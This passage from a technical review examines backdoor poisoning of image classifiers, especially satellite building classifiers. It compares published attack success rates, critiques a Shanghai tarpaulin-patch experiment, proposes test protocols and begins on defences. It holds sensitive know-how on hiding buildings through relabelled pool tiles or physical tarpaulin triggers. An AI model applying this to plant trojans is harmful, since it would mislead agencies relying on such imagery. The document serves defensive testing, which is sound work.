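Training on the altered koalas then teaches the network roughly what the mislabelled cats would have taught it.

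The table compares gradient matching with two simpler attacks. One adds the trigger to images of the target class and keeps their correct labels. The other uses real photographs of the trigger with false labels. The attacker poisoned 26 to 30 images each time, or 0.23% to 0.29% of the training set. Each result in the table is an average of three trials.

| Trigger | Layers trained | Trigger added, true labels | Real photographs, false labels | Gradient matching, true labels |
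|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last | 0.0% | 99.3% | 95.2% |
| Sunglasses | All | 0.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | Last | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | All | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tennis ball | Last | 0.0% | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| Tennis ball | All | 0.1% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | Last | 0.0% | 77.9% | 87.1% |
| Phone | All | 0.0% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

The two-feature model predicts the near-zero column. That column is also the closest match to laying tarpaulins in empty fields, because an attacker who does so relies on an unaltered object and a true label. That method had no effect at a share of about 0.25%, but this result doesn't show whether it works at 10% or 30%.

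Gradient matching did better than false labels on the animal photographs. The best dirty-label attack is still the upper bound, but this result shows that a tester who tries only the simplest one can easily set that bound too low. With all layers trained, gradient matching led by 2 points for the tennis ball, less than the standard deviation of 4 to 5 points between trials. It led by 5 points for the phone, slightly more than the standard deviations there.

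The success rates may be somewhat too high because Dao and colleagues measured them on all of the trigger photographs, including the half they had used to compute the pixel changes. If the attack worked on every photograph in that half, an overall rate of 75.3% would mean a rate of 50.6% on the other half.

The attack worked much less well when training used falsely labelled images with a picture of the object pasted in, and testing used the real object. With all layers trained, the attack succeeded 26.6% of the time for the tennis ball and 1.2% for the phone. A pasted picture looks identical every time, so the network memorises it without learning how the real object varies. A test that pastes the same square into both training and test tiles would not reveal this weakness.

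The older clean-label methods also did badly, so resisting them alone is not a demanding test for a classifier. Turner and colleagues' method succeeded less than 2% of the time in seven of the eight settings, and Saha and colleagues' method succeeded 1.1% of the time for the tennis ball and 0.1% for the phone.

### Poisoned share and type of network

In further runs with the tennis ball, the success rate depended strongly on how many images the attacker altered. With changes of up to 16 brightness levels, it was 16.5% when the attacker altered 2.5% of the koala images, 64.6% at 10% and 93.2% at 30%. Even at 30%, the altered images made up only about 0.7% of the training set, because koalas are one of 46 classes.

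This makes the figures hard to apply to a building classifier, which has two classes. If half of the 3,650 Shanghai tiles show no building, altering 10% of that class takes 183 tiles, or 5% of the whole set, while altering 0.23% of the whole set takes eight. The experiments do not show whether the share of the class or the share of the whole set matters, so a tester should report both.

The attack also depended on knowing the network. Images computed for the ResNet18 network succeeded 81.5% of the time on ResNet18 and at most 0.4% of the time on three other types. When Dao and colleagues computed the images for all four types at once, the rates were 87.4%, 88.5%, 93.7% and 37.2%. An attacker who can narrow the choice to a few likely networks can therefore target them all. But this second test included only networks used to compute the images, so it does not show whether the attack would work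 on a network the attacker did not expect.

Dao and colleagues tried fifteen defences, and most failed. Two methods that filter the training data removed some altered images, but often removed many clean ones too. One method that repairs the finished model worked well. The attack lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 2 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the trojan.

A company that processes the image tiles could carry out this attack, but someone working on the ground could not. The faint pixel changes may be lost if the project later resizes or compresses the tiles. Testers should therefore make the changes at the stage where the attacker would have access, then run the project's own processing on the altered tiles.

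### How false labels alone can plant a trojan

An attacker who controls only labels must use a trigger that already appears in some training images. Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, give the example of pictures taken on cloudy days. If every cloudy picture in the training set carries the same false label, the model may learn to output that label whenever the sky is cloudy.

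In a building classifier, the feature could be a swimming pool. The attacker finds tiles that show a house with a pool and changes their labels to "no building". These labels are false, so each tile gives the strong push in the two-feature model. Later, the trigger can be a pool that is already there or one the attacker adds.

The feature must be rare enough for the attacker to relabel most of the images that have it. Suppose that 400 building tiles show a pool and the attacker relabels 40. A model that cannot distinguish those 40 from the other 360 minimizes its loss by giving all 400 a 10% probability of "no building", so it still detects the houses. If only 60 tiles show a pool and the attacker relabels 50, that probability rises to 83%, and the model no longer detects the houses. Rong and colleagues add that the feature should be simple, so that the model learns it before other shortcuts,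 and easy to add to a new image with a small edit.

Their experiment used a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom right corner of the image as the feature, rather than clouds. They computed this sum for every training image and relabelled the 5% with the highest values. They then measured success separately on test images that already had the feature and on images to which they had added it by slightly editing the corner. Random guessing would score 10%.

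| Images and network | Feature already present | Feature added |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, simple network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

With only 2% of the labels changed, most edited images failed to trigger the trojan in ResNet20, but images with the natural feature still often triggered it.

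Rong and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as slight. For ResNet20 it should be close to 4 points, because about 5% of ordinary test images contain the trigger feature, roughly nine-tenths of those belong to other classes, and the model gives 89.9% of them the attacker's label. The loss follows from using a trigger that occurs in normal images. A careful user would notice a 4-point drop on a large test set, but not on 200 tiles.

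### Choosing which labels to change

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presents FLIP, a method for computing which labels to falsify once the attacker has chosen a trigger. The attacker trains a model on an ordinary dirty-label dataset and records how its weights change. The attacker then searches for labels on the clean images that would make the weights change in the same way, and falsifies the labels that help most.

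Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs. The trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. With 1,500 false labels (3% of the training set), the classifier labeled 99.7% of triggered trucks as "deer", and its clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. For three other pairs of classes, the attack succeeded on between 94.4% and 99.4% of triggered images.

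Their attempt with a different trigger, a small patch in one corner, reached a success rate of only 32.4%, against 99.9% in the original paper. The original used patches in all four corners, so the two runs aren't directly comparable. But this seemingly minor change may explain the gap, and a tester who had run only the one-corner version would have underestimated the threat.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, reduced the number of false labels much further. Their method, GCB, looks for a feature that a network can learn from very few examples. It trains three networks together:

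- A generator produces two versions of an image, depending on a switch that is either off or on.
- A recogniser tries to work out from the result whether the switch was on.
- A discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones.

Training rewards the generator when the recogniser can easily tell the two versions apart and the discriminator cannot easily tell them from real images. All three networks also receive the true label, which encourages the generator to vary features other than those that define the class. The attacker then uses the recogniser to find the real training images that look most like the "on" version, and relabels them. Later, the generator turns any new image into its "on" version, which acts as the trigger.

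On CIFAR-10, GCB succeeded on 97.9% of triggered images when the attacker relabelled 0.5% of the images outside the target class, or 225 photographs. In a separate set of runs, it succeeded on 100% with 0.5% relabelled and 98.5% with 0.1%, or 45 photographs. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point. Success rates were lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at 92.1% with 0.5% relabelled and 45.9% with 0.1%.

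An annotator who sees only part of the data can also use the method. With access to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, Xu, Yang and colleagues still reached 90.3%, compared with 20.4% for FLIP. They report that FLIP works poorly when the attacker guesses the wrong type of network, whereas Jha and colleagues describe it as robust to limited knowledge of the network. A tester should not rely on either account, and can run FLIP once with the same type of network as the target classifier and once with a different type.

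| Attack on CIFAR-10 | False labels | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner feature, already present | 5% | 89.9% | About 4 points (estimate) |
| Corner feature, added | 5% | 48.2% | The same model |
| FLIP, trucks to deer | 3% | 99.7% | 3.1 points |
| GCB | 0.5% of images outside the target class | 97.9% | Under 0.5 points |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because FLIP moves one class to another in this test while the other attacks move every class to the target.

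GCB's results overstate its threat to overhead classifiers, because the attacker has to run each new image through the generator and supply its true class. Someone who can only falsify labels and place objects on the ground cannot edit a satellite's images this way. FLIP's wave pattern also requires editing each new image. Of the label-only results, only Rong and colleagues' rates for features already present in the images require no editing at test time.

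One popular filter for finding wrong labels did not isolate GCB's false labels, and five training methods designed to tolerate label errors also failed as defences. Xu, Yang and colleagues caution that the filter result applies only to the settings they tried.

### Pools and bare soil

Overhead images might suit a label-only attack better than ordinary photographs do, but this is conjecture. Pools, bare soil, car parks and solar panels recur across a city at nearly the same scale and from nearly the same angle. A model could learn a compact blue shape more easily than a cloudy sky. The attacker could also find the right tiles without looking at them, because OpenStreetMap marks many swimming pools. The trigger could be a real object, such as a blue sheet placed in a garden, or a pool already at the site that the attacker wants to hide.

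However, a common feature requires many false labels, and each may require deleting every building outline in a tile. The trojan would also hide other houses with pools. If 60 tiles in a Shanghai-sized set of 1,825 building tiles had pools, the classifier would miss the buildings in about 3% of the building tiles. That is about three tiles in a validation set with 100 building tiles, too few to distinguish from chance, but checking the pool tiles separately would reveal the trojan.

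A feature picked by hand may also work less well than a computed one. Xu, Yang and colleagues tested a version of their attack that relabelled the darkest photographs and darkened the test images. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 42.9% of the time with 1% of the labels changed and 11.4% of the time with 0.5% changed. The full method succeeded 100% of the time in both cases. They note that other hand-picked features might do better.

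No preprint appears to have repeated gradient matching, FLIP or GCB on overhead images, though journals may contain work that preprint searches miss. All the success rates above come from digits, animals, faces and other everyday pictures. The closest experiment is Lanier and colleagues' simulation, which pasted plain patches into correctly labelled Shanghai tiles but used none of these methods. Dey and Islam list satellite imagery among the areas where their own method of checking labels might fail. Dao and colleagues' lower success rate on animals than on faces suggests that a small object in a varied scene, such as a tarpaulin among roofs, is harder to use as a trigger.

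### A test for overhead tiles

A tester can fill this gap with a fairly small set of experiments. The design below uses the building classifier and a training set of 3,650 tiles, so 0.25% is 9 tiles, 1% is 37, 3% is 110 and 10% is 365.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Share of the training set | Trigger in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarpaulin, false labels | Images and labels | 0.25%, 1%, 3%, 10% | Simulated tarpaulin on roofs |
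| Tarpaulin, true labels | Images | 1%, 3%, 10% | The same |
| Gradient matching | Images | 0.25%, 1%, 3%, 10% | The same |
| FLIP | Labels | 0.25%, 1%, 3% | The same |
| Relabelled pools | Labels | Half, then all, of the building tiles with pools | Unseen houses with pools, and simulated blue sheets |

The dirty-label row gives the bound for the simulated tarpaulin. GCB is missing because its trigger needs an edited image, but a project that receives its images through an outside company should add it. The tester should run gradient matching and FLIP once each with the victim's type of network and once each with a different type.

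An attack's success depends on which tiles are poisoned as well as how many. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues) points out that early clean-label attacks picked images at random, although some images contribute much more to the attack than others. Testing with randomly chosen images therefore understates what a careful attacker could do. A simple alternative for the tarpaulin attack with true labels is to pick the empty tiles on which a clean model is least confident, since its error is largest on those tiles.

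The tester should reproduce each published attack on its original images before trying it on overhead tiles. If FLIP reaches 99% on trucks but 5% on roofs, the low figure reflects something about roofs. Without the truck result, it might only reflect a mistake in the code. The tester should also keep the images used to compute an attack out of the test set, and measure how often clean models give the triggered images the target label. In Dey and Islam's experiments, a clean model labeled 0.1% of triggered trucks as the target class, but it labeled 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because it sometimes mistakes dogs for cats even without a trigger.

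Three training runs per setting, the usual number in these papers, are enough when the results barely vary. FLIP's 99.7% had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. But one of Dao and colleagues' attacks averaged 32.2% over three runs with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 31 points either way. Ten runs with the same spread would reduce it to 9 points. A sensible plan is to start with three runs for every setting and increase to ten wherever the results clearly differ or the rate is between about 10% and 90%.

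An average over training runs can also mask how often the attack succeeds. Unlike a dishonest contractor, an attacker who supplies only images or labels has to accept the result of the victim's single training run. The tester should therefore also report the fraction of runs in which the trigger hid more than half of the buildings. If this happens in none of ten runs, the chance of it happening in the next could still be as high as 26%.

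## Testing a physical trojan that keeps its true label

Only one published experiment on overhead images appears to require the attacker both to keep labels true and to use a trigger that could be a real object. Lanier and colleagues ran it in 2023 on satellite tiles of Shanghai. Their attacker wants to hide buildings from a classifier but can only poison places where no building stands. The trojan barely worked, but the experiment's design allows several explanations, and some of them would not stop a more careful attacker.

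### From patch to roof

The experiment used SpaceNet's Shanghai tiles, resized to 224 pixels, and had five stages:

1. The attacker computes a patch that already works as an evasion attack on a network called VGG-19. The victim uses a different network, ResNet-152, because Lanier and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the exact type.
2. A segmentation model finds tiles that are mostly water, and the software leaves them out, since a patch floating on the sea would be unrealistic. In a check on 50 ocean images, this filter classified 92% correctly.
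3. The software blends the patch into building-free training tiles until 1%, 10%, 15% or 30% of the training set contains it. The labels stay "no building".
4. The victim trains ResNet-152, starting from weights learned on everyday photographs and randomly flipping and rotating the tiles.
5. For the test, a second segmentation model outlines buildings, and the software places the patch entirely inside an outline, covering no more than a set fraction of the roof.

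Lanier and colleagues checked the building outlines only by eye, saying they had no correct outlines for comparison. They could have used SpaceNet's own outlines, from which they derived the labels, for both the check and the placement.

The researchers made some patches with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual way of computing an evasion pattern. They made others with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network turns random numbers into a patch and a second network is trained to distinguish patched images from real ones. On handwritten digits, the GAN patches cut a classifier's accuracy from 99% to 32%, but they were easy to see. The researchers therefore tried blending the patch with the image underneath, and found that a "soft light" blend, which imitates diffuse light falling on the scene, looked the most natural. It is unclear from the trojan results which blend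 they used.

The decision to start from evasion patches was based on a small test with 30 tiles of Rio de Janeiro. The attacker knew everything about the VGG-19 classifier and could change the whole image. The table also includes FGSM, which is faster than PGD and normally takes one large step instead of many small ones.

| Attack and size of change | Buildings missed, of 20 | Empty tiles labelled "building", of 10 |
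|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| PGD, 0.3 | 1 | 6 |
| PGD, 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| PGD, 1 | 17 | 1 |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 0 | 7 |
| FGSM, 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| FGSM, 1 | 0 | 8 |

Only the two larger PGD changes hid buildings. FGSM caused empty land to be classified as buildings, which is the opposite of what this attacker wants. Evasion attacks can fool an overhead classifier, but a pattern that causes errors may be useless for hiding a building. The test also provides little evidence about a patch confined to one roof.

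### Results at four poisoned shares

Lanier and colleagues divided each poisoned model's accuracy by that of an ordinary model, which they report as 93%, so a result of 100% means no loss of accuracy. A successful trojan would produce a low result on patched tiles and a high one on clean tiles.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned tiles | PGD, patched | PGD, clean | GAN, patched | GAN, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
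| 1% | 37 | 101% | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 365 | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| 15% | 548 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| 30% | 1,095 | 97% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The lowest figure, 89%, corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%. The test patches lay only on buildings, so the model missed about 17% of the patched buildings in that setting and between 6% and 11% in the other seven. Lanier and colleagues call the trojan a very weak attack, although their conclusion also describes the GAN patches as moderately successful when the poisoned share is low.

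In five of the eight settings, the model did better on patched tiles than on clean ones, although a patch that hides buildings should lower accuracy. This may be because the patched tiles all contain buildings, while the clean score and the 93% baseline also include empty land. In the Rio sample, the clean classifier got 19 of 20 building tiles right but only 8 of 10 empty ones. If building tiles are also easier in Shanghai, a model with no trojan would score above the 93% baseline on them, and the table understates the patches' effect. Lanier and colleagues could have avoided this problem by reporting accuracy on the same building tiles with and without the patch.

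### How far the numbers can be trusted

The paper gives the size of the Shanghai test set as 1,389 images in the section on trojans and 927 in the appendix. The larger figure is also the size of the Rio test set, and the smaller one is more likely to be right. However, 927 is 20% of the Shanghai tiles, while the paper reports that the researchers held out 25%.

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.93 and n = 927, this is 0.84 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±1.6 points, compared with ±1.3 for 1,389 images. The margin on the difference between two such scores is roughly ±2.5 points. If only half of the test tiles contained buildings and received a patch, the margins would be wider.

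The 101% for PGD patches corresponds to a gain of 0.9 points, or about 8 images in 927, and is therefore too small to be evidence of a real improvement. Lanier and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a little poisoning may have improved the training. The falls to 96% and 97% are between 2.8 and 3.7 points, close to the limit of what the test can detect. Only the fall of about 10 points, for the GAN patch at a 1% share, clearly exceeds the sampling error.

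That result is hard to explain as a trojan. Raising the share from 1% to 10% gives the network ten times as many examples linking the patch to "no building", but the effect almost vanished. Clean-label attacks can vary a lot between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so a single unlucky one could account for the result.

The patch may also have acted as an evasion attack, as its makers intended. With only 37 poisoned tiles, the network would have seen the patch too rarely to learn anything about it, so the patch could still confuse it. With 365, the network may have learned to classify scenes correctly despite the patch, much as developers harden a model by training it on evasion examples. This would explain why the effect was largest at the smallest share, but the published tables can't confirm it because they give no result for patched tiles on an unpoisoned model. If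 an unpoisoned model also missed 17% of the buildings in patched tiles, the experiment would provide no evidence of a trojan.

### Was the classifier too inaccurate?

Lanier and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak result. The first is that a trojan may need an extremely accurate model to work, and theirs was only good.

Other experiments are evidence against this. Zeng and colleagues poisoned a 200-class photograph classifier that labelled only 65% of ordinary test images correctly. They altered 50 of the 100,000 training images and kept their true labels, and their computed trigger succeeded 85.8% of the time. The attack on the So2Sat satellite tiles succeeded every time on a classifier that was about 62% accurate, though it used false labels.

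The two-feature model used earlier to show how a true label weakens a trigger even predicts the opposite, that an uncertain classifier should be easier to poison with true labels. In that example, the empty field contributed 3 to the logit, so the model's error on a correctly labelled field with a tarpaulin was 0.047. Suppose a less confident model gives the field a weight of only 1, and the building the same weight in the opposite direction. The error on the field then rises to 0.27, and the tarpaulin's weight only has to exceed 1 to hide a building. The number of training steps needed, on the same scale as before, falls from 386 to about 6.

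### Did the patch vary too much?

The paper also suggests that even small differences between the patches in the training tiles can stop a network from learning the association. It states this as an observation but reports no comparison between fixed and varying patches. Its GAN can produce a different patch from each set of random numbers, and the paper does not make clear whether all the tiles received the same patch.

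Good evidence suggests that a trojan weakens when its trigger at test time differs from the one used in training. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that standard attacks become far less effective when the trigger's place or appearance changes after training. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on DETR, a type of object detector, trained with a 50-pixel trigger in the top-left corner of the image. The attack succeeded 87% of the time with that trigger, and less often with a larger or smaller one. In related runs with triggers 10 to 40 pixels wide, the success rate averaged about 4% over 144 positions across the image.

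The Shanghai experiment probably had such a mismatch. The patch could lie anywhere on open ground during training, but had to fit inside a roof during the test, so its size may have changed along with its surroundings.

A constant patch can also fail if the labels are true. Zeng and colleagues put a fixed patch on 25 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 88.1% of the time when they falsified the labels and 2.6% when they did not. Variation may have weakened the Shanghai attack, but the true labels alone could have made it fail.

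### Did the empty land hide the patch from training?

Lanier and colleagues' remaining explanation is that the patch appeared only where there were no buildings, so the network could learn from the missing buildings and ignore the patch. They call the patch a confounder. The two-feature model also describes this weakening effect of true labels.

Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for this explanation in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, an earlier version of the tennis-ball study. They added photographs of a person wearing sunglasses to the training set, labelled with that person's real name, and tested whether sunglasses would make the classifier mistake someone else for that person. For four of five pairs of people, it never did, even when the added photographs made up 10% of the target person's images. For the fifth pair, the classifier made this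 mistake 81.5% of the time, but the rate was already 26.2% before they added any of these photographs. They suspect that the target person's own eyeglasses, visible in some of the ordinary images, resembled the sunglasses.

If a city's empty tiles already include many blue ponds, a classifier may associate blue shapes, including tarpaulins, with "no building" even without poisoning. A tester who measured only the poisoned model would mistakenly count this effect as part of the trojan.

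A true label does not always protect a model, however. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) tried nearly the same attack on object detectors. They scattered a small noise pattern over the background of everyday photographs, left every annotation unchanged, and later placed the pattern on objects. To make sure the pattern did not just cover the object, they used only objects at least five times its width and height. They also tested clean models, a comparison the Shanghai experiment lacked.

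| Detector | Share of training images altered | Objects hidden, poisoned model | Objects hidden, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% |

The pattern hid far more objects from the poisoned models than from the clean ones, so it was working as a trojan. Even with 1% of the images altered, it hid 43.9% of objects from YOLOv3.

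The difference between detectors and whole-tile classifiers probably comes from how they use the background. YOLO, for example, divides an image into a grid and learns to predict whether an object is centred in each cell. When the noise pattern fills most of a background cell, there is little else in the cell to learn from, so the detector learns to associate the pattern with "no object". A whole-tile classifier gives one answer for the entire scene, and the bare ground around a patch is already enough to determine that answer.

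Cheng and colleagues' rates depend on a fixed pattern size. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with patterns scaled to the object, and it hid only 32% to 38% of objects on three detectors. Training with patterns of random sizes raised this to between 55% and 80%. Size should be less of a problem for an attacker targeting satellite images, where it hardly varies.

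The empty-land explanation therefore fits the Shanghai result best, but only for classifiers that label whole tiles. It gives no reason to think that a detector for vehicles or buildings is safe from a physical trojan.

Success also depends on how much of the target class is poisoned. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a plain trigger with true labels succeeded more than 90% of the time once it appeared on 70% of the target class. If half of the Shanghai training tiles were empty, the 30% setting put the patch on 60% of the empty tiles, which is not far below that level. In the CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy on the target class also dropped from 94% to about 85%, so checking each class separately would have exposed the attack.

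Another possible reason, which Lanier and colleagues don't discuss, is that most built-up tiles contain several buildings. SpaceNet's four cities average about 12 building outlines per tile. If a patch covers part of one roof while eleven other houses remain visible, "building" is still the right answer, and a trojan has to override all of that evidence to change the classifier's output. Hiding one isolated building may therefore be easier than the task in the experiment.

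### Real objects on faces

The Shanghai result differs sharply from that of an experiment on faces. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven everyday objects on or near their faces, 3,205 images in all. They labeled the photographs containing an object with the name of a chosen target person and made them 25% of the training set. The table shows how often new photographs with the object received the target's name, averaged over all ten possible targets. Without the object, the rate was about 10%, as expected with ten people.

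| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Six of the seven objects exceeded 90% on two of the three networks, where the earrings did worst. On DenseNet, the earrings reached 85%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 63%, so a user would have noticed a problem.

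The earrings failed because of their position. The networks relied mostly on features in the middle of the face, and the earrings hung at its edge. When Wenger and colleagues edited the images to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%. Tests on overhead images should therefore place the trigger in several positions. A tarpaulin beside a house may be a less effective trigger than the same tarpaulin on the roof, even if it is equally visible in both places.

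The attack also survived most of the types of image damage tested. With the sunglasses and the bandana, the attack's success rate stayed high under blurring, compression and noise, in some cases even after accuracy on ordinary photographs had visibly dropped. Poor image quality may therefore reduce a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images before it stops a large trigger from working.

The gap between the Shanghai and face results can't be attributed to the labels alone, because Wenger and colleagues also used real photographs, larger triggers and close-ups with one face in each image. Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence of how true labels affect a plain physical trigger. They put a white square on 50 correctly labelled images of bullfrogs, then showed the trained model the same square on a phone screen. Neither the square nor a patch of random noise had a visible effect. Their computed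 patch worked, but they demonstrated this only in a video and gave no success rate.

### From pasted triggers to real ones

Lanier and colleagues simulated a physical attack by pasting the patch into both the training and test tiles, so no sensor recorded it. Whether such a simulation predicts a real object's effect depends heavily on the task.

Wenger and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, and real ones then triggered the trojan about as often as digital ones. In the later tennis-ball study, training on pictures with pasted objects worked far less well when the trigger was a real object.

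Object detectors show a larger gap between synthetic and physical triggers. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) filmed traffic signs and cars with real triggers and found that trojans trained on synthetic triggers worked poorly outdoors. Dunnett and colleagues used the same collection of real signs to measure this loss of effectiveness. They trained detectors on street scenes with a pasted blue square, then tested them on other street scenes with pasted squares and on real signs with physical squares.

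The table shows how many signs disappeared from the detectors' output. In the simpler attack, the attacker pastes the square onto a sign and deletes the sign's box from the annotations. The other attack, BadDet+, also changes the training to penalise the detector whenever it confidently recognises a sign with the square on it.

| Detector | Deleted boxes, pasted square | Deleted boxes, real square | BadDet+, pasted square | BadDet+, real square |
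|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% | 14.5% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 0.5% | 94.9% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 94.4% | 70.3% | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 35.5% | 93.0% | 65.6% |

Every rate fell by between 4 and 45 points when the square was real. The two sets of signs also differ in scenery and camera, so the real square may not have caused the whole drop. Even when the attacker controlled the training, the rates fell by 13 to 34 points.

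A detector can memorise a pasted square that looks the same every time, as the networks in the tennis-ball study did with pasted pictures. To avoid this, *DETOUR* photographs a mug from several sides and pastes the photos at many sizes and positions during training. *Detector Collapse* (2024) uses varied pictures of basketballs. Its attack's success rate stayed high on footage of a real basketball filmed from 1 to 5 m away and at angles from 15° to 165°.

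The gap between a pasted square and a real tarpaulin should be smaller in satellite images, because distance and angle vary less. The two still differ in colour, blur, shadow and resizing. Nobody appears to have measured how much these differences affect a trojan in satellite images.

An attacker who lays tarpaulins in fields and later on a roof has real objects in both the training images and the final image, and the same satellite may photograph all of them. This attacker avoids the drop in success rate that occurs when a trojan trained on pasted triggers is tested on real ones. A tester who trains on pasted tarpaulins and orders only a few satellite images for the final check may see that drop and wrongly conclude that real tarpaulins could not have planted the trojan.

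### A test that separates a trojan from an evasion patch

A better version of the Shanghai experiment would train two sets of models in the same way on the same tiles, but with the trigger added to some of the empty tiles for one set. The tester would then show every model the same building tiles in three forms: with no object, with an ordinary object on the roof, and with the trigger in the same place. Cheng and colleagues compared clean and poisoned models but did not include an ordinary object. That control is needed because, in Shrestha and colleagues' work on printed patterns, an ordinary print of the same size fooled detectors almost as often as a computed one.

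The figures below are invented. The tester has 400 tiles, each showing one building, and uses a plain grey sheet as the ordinary object. Each percentage is the share of tiles that a model labels "no building". The table includes two poisoned models, from separate experiments, to show how a trojan's results would compare with those of an evasion patch that training has not strengthened.

| Model | No object | Grey sheet | Trigger | Trigger minus grey sheet |
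|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| Poisoned, with a trojan | 6% | 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| Poisoned, without a trojan | 6% | 9% | 21% | 12 points |

Nobody has tampered with the clean model, so its row shows the effects that don't come from poisoning. Covering part of the roof with any sheet raises the share of buildings the model misses by 3 percentage points, and the trigger's pattern adds another 12 points, which are due to evasion.

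To find the trojan's effect, the tester subtracts the clean model's gap from the poisoned model's gap:

trojan effect = (trigger − grey sheet, poisoned model) − (trigger − grey sheet, clean model)

For the model with a trojan, the difference is 48 − 12 = 36 points. For the other poisoned model it is 12 − 12 = 0, even though that model's miss rate is 15 points higher with the trigger than with no object. A tester who had only the last row and no grey sheet would probably report a weak trojan, and the GAN result from Shanghai could be an example.

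With 400 tiles, the 95% margin of error on the trojan effect is about ±7 percentage points if the tester treats the four percentages as independent. Using the same tiles throughout usually makes the margin smaller. This margin covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test tiles, so the tester should also train several clean and several poisoned models, calculate the effect for each clean-poisoned pair and report how much it varies.

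The ordinary object should match the trigger's size, position and approximate brightness, but must not look too much like it. In one of Dao and colleagues' 2024 tests, a fake beard triggered the trojan 98.7% of the time and similar-looking objects did so 50.8% of the time. If the trigger is a yellow tarpaulin and the ordinary object is a slightly paler yellow one, the trojan may respond to both, and subtracting one result from the other would hide most of the trojan's effect. A grey sheet is safer for the main comparison. The tester can add the paler tarpaulin as a fourth form to learn whether harmless roof covers would set off the trojan.

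The tester should start with single-building tiles, where the attack is most likely to work, and then repeat the comparison on tiles with 2, 5 and 12 buildings to see how quickly the effect disappears. The tests should also cover a wide range of poisoned shares, because a real trojan should generally grow stronger as its share rises, and the GAN patch in Shanghai did not.

In the physical stage, the tester lays the trigger and the grey sheet on the same roofs on different days and orders satellite images of the roofs with each sheet and with neither. The models from the digital stage can classify these images without retraining. For comparison, the tester pastes simulated sheets onto the imagery of the bare roofs. If the pasted trigger hides 15 of 25 buildings and the real one hides 5, the simulation has overstated the attack's effect on these models. The tester could then train a second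 set of models on satellite images of real tarpaulins in fields to find out whether an attacker who never edits an image could do better.

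## Searching the data and the model for a trojan, and removing it

Unlike a tester who plants a trojan, the user of a suspect classifier does not know the trigger and has to look for traces of tampering in the training data, the model or its outputs on new images. An agency that trains its own classifier can examine all three. One that buys a finished model often gets the weights but no training tiles, and one that pays for an online service can only send it images and read the results.

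### Records and hashes

The Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA catalogue lists Machine Learning Data Integrity as a countermeasure and describes the integrity of the training set as imperative when a critical mission depends on the model. A sensible first step in an overhead-imagery project is to record every tile's satellite, date, supplier and processing steps, along with the person or map edit behind its label.

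The project can also keep a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if even one pixel does. Large datasets are sometimes spread over many web domains, and Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy a domain whose registration has lapsed and serve altered images from it. Anyone who has a hash from before the sale can detect the swap. Hashes don't help if the attacker altered the file before anyone computed them, or if the trigger is a physical object in the scene, such as a tarpaulin in a field.

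Labels from OpenStreetMap need a record of the account and changeset behind each building outline, so that if one outline turns out to be false, the project can check everything else drawn from that account. The project can also download the map again a few months later and list the training labels that volunteers have since reversed. Most of that list will probably be honest corrections and new buildings, and vandalism detectors such as Ovid could help to sort it.

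### Filters for wrong labels

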